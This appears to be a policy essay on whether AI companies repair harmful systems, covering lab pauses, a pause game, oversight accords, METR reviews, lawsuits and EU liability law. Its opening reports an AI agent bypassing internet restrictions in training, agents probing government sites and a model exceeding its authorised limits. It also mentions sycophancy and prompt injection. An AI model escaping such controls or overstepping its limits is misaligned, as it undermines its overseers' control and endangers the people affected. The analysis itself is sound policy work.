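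On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models in which they could operate software tools. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to OpenAI's agents having probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its controls, publicly and at considerable expense, yet it had another escape within a month. This favours the hard-problem view, though more time might have produced better controls.

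At the end of September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model reached the public. After releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, and it seems to have kept that promise here. But it was under intense scrutiny by then, so it is hard to know whether it would otherwise have done the same.

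### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of safety rules that the company writes for itself, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

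The exception is the most direct evidence that competition limits what a laboratory will do for safety, because it depends on the position of the laboratory's rivals and not on how dangerous the laboratory's own model is. Transformer, a publication about AI, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. The headline was too strong, since Anthropic voluntarily paused part of its training within six months. But the company chose which parts to stop and for how long, whereas under the old policy it had committed itself in advance.

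### Two laboratories deciding whether to pause

A simple game explains why a laboratory might want everyone to pause but still refuse to pause alone. Suppose two equal laboratories must each decide whether to pause for three months to improve their safeguards. If only one pauses, the other gains a lead worth 6 units of profit, and the one that paused loses 6. Each laboratory that carries on also creates a risk of a serious accident, which would make customers and governments lose trust in the whole industry. On average, each such risk loses both laboratories 4 units. These numbers are invented. The table shows the result for one laboratory.

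| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory pauses | 0 | −10 |
| This laboratory carries on | +2 | −8 |

Each laboratory does better by 2 if it carries on, whatever its rival does. Both therefore carry on and lose 8 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had paused. The same prisoner's dilemma can stop two firms from repairing a product, but here one laboratory's accident also hurts its competitor.

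The result depends on *L*, the value of the lead that a laboratory gives up by pausing alone, and *A*, its own accident losses that the pause prevents. A laboratory gains by pausing alone only if *A* is greater than *L*, but two laboratories gain by pausing together whenever *A* is greater than zero. So they need an agreement only when *A* lies between zero and *L*, as it does in the table, where *A* is 4 and *L* is 6.

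An accident can give both laboratories reason to pause. Suppose a break-in led both to raise their estimate of *A* from 4 to 7. A laboratory that carried on while its rival paused would then get 6 − 7 = −1, compared with 0 if it paused too. If both carried on, each would lose 14, compared with 13 for one that paused alone. Each would therefore pause whatever the other did. *L* can also be small if the pause is short or the laboratory is so far ahead that nobody will overtake it.

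The events of 2026 fit these conditions quite well. Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for the case in which *L* is large, and OpenAI paused after an accident, at first for only two weeks. But these events don't confirm that there is a dilemma between the laboratories, because the game could have fit almost anything they did. Nobody outside the companies knows how they estimate *A* or *L*, so a higher estimate of *A* could explain any pause and a lower one could explain any decision to carry on. A company might also carry on because it sincerely thinks its safeguards are good enough, in which case an agreement with its rivals would not change its mind.

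The table also leaves out externalities, such as the harm the attack did to Hugging Face, so even two laboratories that coordinated perfectly might resume training sooner than the public would want.

### Amodei's request and Zuckerberg's answer

Anthropic's leaders describe their position in terms much like those of the game. In its August post, the company distinguished a single company's decisions to put safety before speed from industry-wide arrangements to prevent a "race-to-the-bottom". It said it was already making such decisions itself, and asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the industry-wide arrangements. The "lawful" condition is there because of antitrust law, and the mechanism has to be verifiable because a laboratory that pauses needs to know that the other one has stopped too.

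Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He proposed three steps, which the news agency ANI summarised in a 2026 report on the reaction to the essay: laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

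OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This support is weaker evidence than it looks, because every laboratory in the game prefers a joint pause to a race, so even one that would cheat has a reason to endorse a pause. Accepting inspectors is stronger evidence because it requires a laboratory to give something up. Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, since a company near the front is less likely to lose its place if everybody slows down.

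The heads of some other companies disagreed, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that laboratories use for training. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example is a fair reply to the claim that a company will never delay a product alone, but it does not answer Amodei's argument, which is about delays that are worthwhile only if competitors delay too. Meta's delay was not one of these if the company lost little by delaying or would have been embarrassed by releasing the model.

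### The White House accord and a faster Anthropic

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

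None of those terms limits how fast a laboratory may train its models, so the accord is not the joint pause in the game. Auditors could still make such a pause easier to arrange later if they saw enough to tell one laboratory what another was doing. A company that ignored the auditors would face embarrassment but no legal penalty, though binding laws could add one.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November give an idea of how much outside reviewers can see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.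 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic was speeding up in the year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public that November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. The game predicts this behavior from a laboratory that wants a joint pause and doesn't have one, though a critic may also call it hypocrisy. METR's figures mostly cover the period before Amodei's essay, so they cannot show whether he changed anything at his own company. They do suggest that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind faster than it used to. If rivals have sped up as much as Anthropic, a two-week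 pause now puts a laboratory as far behind as a four-week pause would have a year earlier.

Before the assessment came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and withholding a roadmap may even be good for safety. But a joint pause depends on laboratories being able to check one another, and competitors could use the information needed for those checks to catch up.

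Outside reviewers can avoid this problem if they see everything and publish only their conclusions, provided that they are free to publish unwelcome ones. Their freedom has varied. Anthropic could veto publication of a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. For the November assessment, METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and which of METR's conclusions depended on them.

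## What has made companies repair harmful systems

OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they train and test their models after publicly embarrassing break-ins. Determining what usually leads an organisation to repair a harmful system requires more cases than these two, including both systems whose owners fixed the harm and systems whose owners did not.

### Seventy-one harms to workers

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's *No Simple Fix* (2024) draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of press reports about harm involving AI. Out of 577 incidents, it identifies 71 between 2008 and 2023 in which a system harmed people who worked for the organisation using it or earned their living through its platform. These workers included teachers, delivery riders and authors selling books on Amazon.

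The researchers counted a harm as fixed if the employer or platform repaired the technology, stopped using it or compensated the workers. If they found no evidence of a fix, they assumed there had been none, because companies do not always keep their promises. Starbucks, for example, promised after a newspaper report to stop making the same person close a shop late at night and open it early the next morning. Later reporting found that it had not stopped.

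Seventy-one cases are too few for ordinary statistics to separate many possible causes, so the researchers used a method called qualitative comparative analysis. They first answered the same yes-or-no questions about every case, such as whether the harm fell within the workers' professional knowledge, whether the workers were hard to replace, and whether they sued, protested, went to the press or complained internally. A computer then grouped the cases with identical answers and calculated how often each group got a fix. If two groups differed in only one answer and both usually got a fix, the computer dropped that answer because it made no difference, and merged the groups. This produced a short list of combinations that usually went with a fix.

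The table shows most of these combinations. The case counts are calculated from the study's percentages, and some cases appear in more than one row.

| What the software did | Workers and their response | Cases | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed workers | Hard to replace; responded in any way | 7 | 6 |
| Managed workers | Expert and hard to replace; complained internally | 3 | 3 |
| Managed workers | Not expert; took legal action | 9 | 7 |
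| Managed workers | Not expert; protested together | 3 | 2 |
| Recommended products or content | Easy to replace; complained internally | 4 | 4 |
| Recommended products or content | Easy to replace; went to the press | 4 | 2 |
| Did a worker's task | Expert and hard to replace; no response | 7 | 5 |
| Did a worker's task | Neither; no response | 5 | 3 |
| Did a worker's task | Neither; took legal action | 3 | 2 |

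The owners seem to have fixed 33 of the 71 harms, or 46 per cent. The study's summary table gives an overall rate of 26 per cent, but that does not fit its other figures, which show a rate of at least 43 per cent for each of the three types of harm in the table.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan conclude that whether a company repairs a harmful system depends on the power of the people harmed. When Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that gave its medical residents only 7 of 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses, the residents, who were hard to replace, protested in an open letter. Workers without recognised expertise more often needed a court or a regulator to intervene. This supports the incentive view, because companies were more likely to make repairs when the people harmed could put pressure on them.

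Some cases fit the engineering view better. Several platforms wrongly removed or flagged material that their own rules allowed, and complaints worked well even for people with little power. The company and the worker wanted the same thing, so somebody only had to point out the mistake. Even when no worker complained, owners fixed many errors in software that did a worker's task. MSN, for instance, illustrated an article with a photograph of the wrong person. The public could see such errors, which gave managers their own reason to correct them.

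There are too few cases to show how much any one response helps. Overall, harms from software that manages workers had a 47 per cent chance of being fixed. If legal action made no difference, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that seven or more of the nine lawsuits ended in a fix. The method also searches many combinations and reports the successful ones, so a few will probably look good by luck. Compensation counts as a fix, so a case can be recorded as a success if a worker wins a payment in court, even if the employer keeps using the same software.

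Relying on press reports adds another bias. All seven internal complaints in the table succeeded, but the public rarely hears about ones that fail. Workers whose employer ignores them may go to a lawyer or a journalist, and their case then counts as a lawsuit or a media campaign. Professionals may also get a reporter's attention more easily than delivery riders do. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge these problems and the fact that 49 of the 71 cases came from the United States.

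### Which part needs repair

Pressure can work only if it reaches someone who can make the repair. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database by how the harm arose. An error, malfunction or bias in the AI contributed to 89 of them. The rest involved causes such as deliberately harmful design, misuse, attacks, poor human supervision, or a working system in an unsuitable setting.

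Starbucks's scheduling software correctly matched staff to the expected number of customers, but it gave employees unpredictable hours and incomes. Better predictions would not have helped them, because the company had asked for low labour costs, not stable shifts.

In another case, the testing company ETS needed to fix its reviewing as well as its software. ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take an English test for a British visa, and the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas as a result.

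We cannot tell from the figure of 89 how many failures engineers could have prevented. Hoffmann writes that such incidents mean either that existing tests are not good enough or that companies do not use them properly. The first explanation fits the hard-problem view and the second usually fits the incentive view, but press reports seldom contain enough detail to choose between them.

Her account of Arkansas shows that a lawsuit can also reveal what the fault is. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state nor the software's vendor found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced both to inspect the code. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, and the errors affected more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme.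 Engineers could have found these errors before the lawsuit if they had been made to check the code.

### Claims against chatbot makers

Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, over the deaths of teenagers. The table lists the main legal events alongside the changes the companies made.

| Date | Legal event | Product change |
|---|---|---|
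| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | |
| December 2024 | A second suit accuses Character.AI of harming young users | Character.AI announces safety features for teenagers |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default, before the suit |
| September 2025 | Garcia testifies before Congress | OpenAI introduces parental controls and announces limits on what ChatGPT discusses with minors |
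| Autumn 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI says it will end back-and-forth chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle five suits | |

Character.AI went furthest, because ending these conversations for minors meant giving up a group of users. The ban came about a year after Garcia sued. *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* (CBS News) reports that the company's earlier safety features had followed two lawsuits. The company referred to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

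Before the settlement, a court refused to dismiss Garcia's case on free-speech grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The ruling raised the chance that the company would have to pay, and it showed other developers that such a claim could survive an early challenge. But the parties settled on undisclosed terms before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

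OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use (PolitiFact, *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*). His parents' lawyer objected that the boy had used the program as OpenAI had built it to work (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). If a court accepts that terms of use can shift responsibility to a 16-year-old, a company can reduce what it expects to pay without changing the product.

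In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge was ruling on whether this suit could proceed alongside one on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

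OpenAI's changes may also have left gaps. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing the company, announced three new cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, months after OpenAI had introduced its first protections for minors. His parents say that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested these claims, but if they are true, the protections either did not cover him or did not work.

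### When the company runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In court papers, it blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) emphasizes how much cash the company was burning. A profitable company might have survived the same lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability alone can close a chatbot service.

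Character.ai still had more than 20 million monthly users and said it would wind down the platform if no buyer made a workable offer, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Closing the service would prevent further harm but also take it away from everyone who used it safely.

Bankruptcy also limits how well liability can deter harm, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A start-up with $5m that could cause $50m of harm can lose only $5m, even if it is certain to lose in court, so it has little financial reason to spend $10m to prevent the harm. Compulsory insurance can help, because the insurer would have to pay and would therefore charge a careless company more.

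### The social media trials of 2026

American law largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young people have therefore challenged the platforms' design, including endless scrolling, videos that play automatically and frequent notifications. The companies control all these features and could change them quickly.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman over her use of their services as a child. It awarded her $6m, of which Meta was to pay 70 per cent. The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375m in penalties for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal against the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta said it would appeal against the New Mexico one.

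Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200bn. At that rate, it takes in its $4.2m share of the Los Angeles award in about 11 minutes and the amount of the New Mexico penalty in about 16 hours. But the Los Angeles verdict could still have a large effect on the companies' plans because the case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate the value of many similar claims. If 3,000 other people each won $6m, the companies would owe $18bn.

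Later defendants have preferred to settle. In June, YouTube settled with a boy who said the platform had damaged his mental health (Claims Journal, *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children*, 2026). In October, Meta settled with a teenager who accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The Meta settlement came during jury selection for the second Los Angeles test trial and left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). A settlement compensates one person, but the company doesn't have to change anything for other users unless the agreement requires it.

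Meta made its largest visible change before any of these verdicts. In September 2024 it began moving teenagers on Instagram into accounts that are private by default and limit who can contact them. Dozens of American states had sued it in October 2023. The threat of losing in court may have been enough to prompt the change, but parents, legislators and foreign regulators were also pressing Meta at the time.

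### Changes that pressure demonstrably caused

A product change that follows a lawsuit may have had another cause. OpenAI made GPT-5 its default nearly three weeks before Raine's parents sued, so their suit cannot have caused that improvement. Thubron writes that OpenAI's later restrictions resulted from the suit, and the timing makes this plausible. But during the same weeks, Congress was holding hearings and California was passing a law on companion chatbots. The Los Angeles Times reports that the lawsuits had prompted California's politicians to act, so some of the lawsuits' effect on companies may have been indirect.

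Better evidence comes from comparing companies or places that faced different pressure. Researchers have compared companies named in the first face-analysis audit with companies that were not. Illinois allows a good comparison between places, because since 2008 its residents have been able to sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, and can claim at least $1,000 for each violation. In 2018, Google offered an app feature that matched users' selfies with museum portraits, but not in Illinois or in Texas, which has a similar law. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois.

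The companies and the technology were the same on both sides of the state border, so the law almost certainly caused the difference. But these companies responded by withholding a product instead of building a version that asked for consent properly. Facebook went further in 2021 and shut down its face recognition system for photographs everywhere, months after a court approved a $650m settlement under the Illinois law. The shutdown affected more people, but it is harder to attribute to the lawsuit because Facebook also faced wider criticism of the technology.

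A European law also changed how platforms rank posts, though only in Europe. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on a profile of the user. Meta gave its European users that choice in August 2023, as the requirement took effect. The law clearly caused the change, but it may not have made users better off. Experiments with chronological feeds have produced mixed results, and people who never find the setting don't benefit from it.

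### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether that one counted software as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's own servers. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

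Liability under the directive is strict, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These rules deal with the obstacle people faced in Arkansas, where the explanation was in code they could not see.

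The directive increases the share of the harm that a firm expects to pay for in the earlier example of deciding whether to repair a fault. It also makes abandoning a product after sale riskier, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update within its control. Terms of use become a much weaker defence, because a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

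The increase applies only to the harms the directive covers: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. A family could use it after a chatbot contributed to a suicide, but a job applicant whom software wrongly rejected could not. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that might have helped with such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

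The directive makes some allowance for the hard-problem view. A company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence does not cover a known defect that nobody can fix. A developer whose agent follows malicious instructions in an email could hardly claim that prompt injection was undiscoverable. It would have to argue that users could not reasonably expect better protection, or keep the agent out of situations where the weakness could injure someone.

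Nobody can yet know how companies will respond. The directive has not taken effect, and the first judgments will probably take years.

### Powers over models and audits

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can act without waiting for victims to sue. Since August 2025 the Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful of these models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, examining a model, and ordering a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

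A fine of this kind does not depend on how many victims come forward. In the worked example, a one-in-ten chance of a $60m fine would be enough to make repairing the fault cheaper than leaving it. The power to withdraw a model could matter even more, as the loss of a permit did for Cruise.

These powers were only about three months old at the start of November 2026, too recent for good evidence of their effect. But companies began to prepare before the Commission could fine them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to meet the duties, while Meta refused. However, signing a code is much easier than delaying a model, and the companies that signed may already have been doing much of what it required.

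Illinois added an AI audit law in July 2026, too recently for it to have shown an effect. Although an audit does not itself make a company pay for harm, anyone who sues could use it as evidence that the company knew about a fault and left it in place. This gives the company a reason to repair the fault, but also a reason to choose an undemanding auditor or define the test narrowly. New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that the result will depend largely on who must comply and who checks.

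### Whether liability delays useful products

Small aircraft are the usual example of liability going too far. Cessna stopped producing piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna started building piston-engine planes again. Demand had also fallen steeply in the 1980s, so lawsuits were probably not the only cause, but the restart suggests they mattered.

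This objection has an economic basis, because a company pays for the injuries its product causes but receives nothing for most of the injuries it prevents. If driverless cars crash much less often than people do, delaying them will lead to more deaths, and no court will make the company or anyone else pay for the delay. Similarly, a chatbot developer that fears lawsuits may tell its model to refuse all conversation about suicide with teenagers, which could leave some of them without a prompt to seek help.

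The effect of liability on companies seems to depend on its size. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending and more new products, and that only very high costs were associated with less of both. Companies can apparently respond to the risk of lawsuits by designing safer products. The study covered physical goods, and software companies may behave differently.

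Lawsuits are also an expensive way of helping victims. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that legal and administrative costs probably exceed a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. They thought product liability was hard to justify for widely sold goods where regulation and reputation already encourage safety. Their argument is much weaker for AI systems whose victims are not customers and whose faults seldom become public, because neither regulation nor reputation then does much to make them safer.

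A legislature can also separate compensation from blame. When lawsuits drove vaccine makers out of the American market in the 1980s, Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund could protect makers of a very beneficial AI system. But a flat tax would cost careful and careless companies the same. To give them a reason to make repairs, the tax would have to rise with the harm each company caused.

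### Whether compliance replaces repair

Companies may also learn to satisfy the law without reducing the harm. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, which courts came to treat as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. An AI company could similarly collect audits, risk assessments and warnings while leaving a profitable design unchanged.

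Meta let European users choose a feed without profiling, but the app switched them back to the ordinary feed when they reopened it. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep users' choice and make the option easier to find. Meta's first version had arguably met the wording of the law, but it took further pressure to bring it closer to the law's purpose.

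This is a good argument for checking results, as American regulators do when they investigate whether a car recall has worked. It is a weaker argument against liability, since strict liability already depends on what happened to the injured person. Under the new European directive, a court may consider a company's compliance with safety rules, but a company that had passed every audit could still have to pay if its chatbot injured someone.
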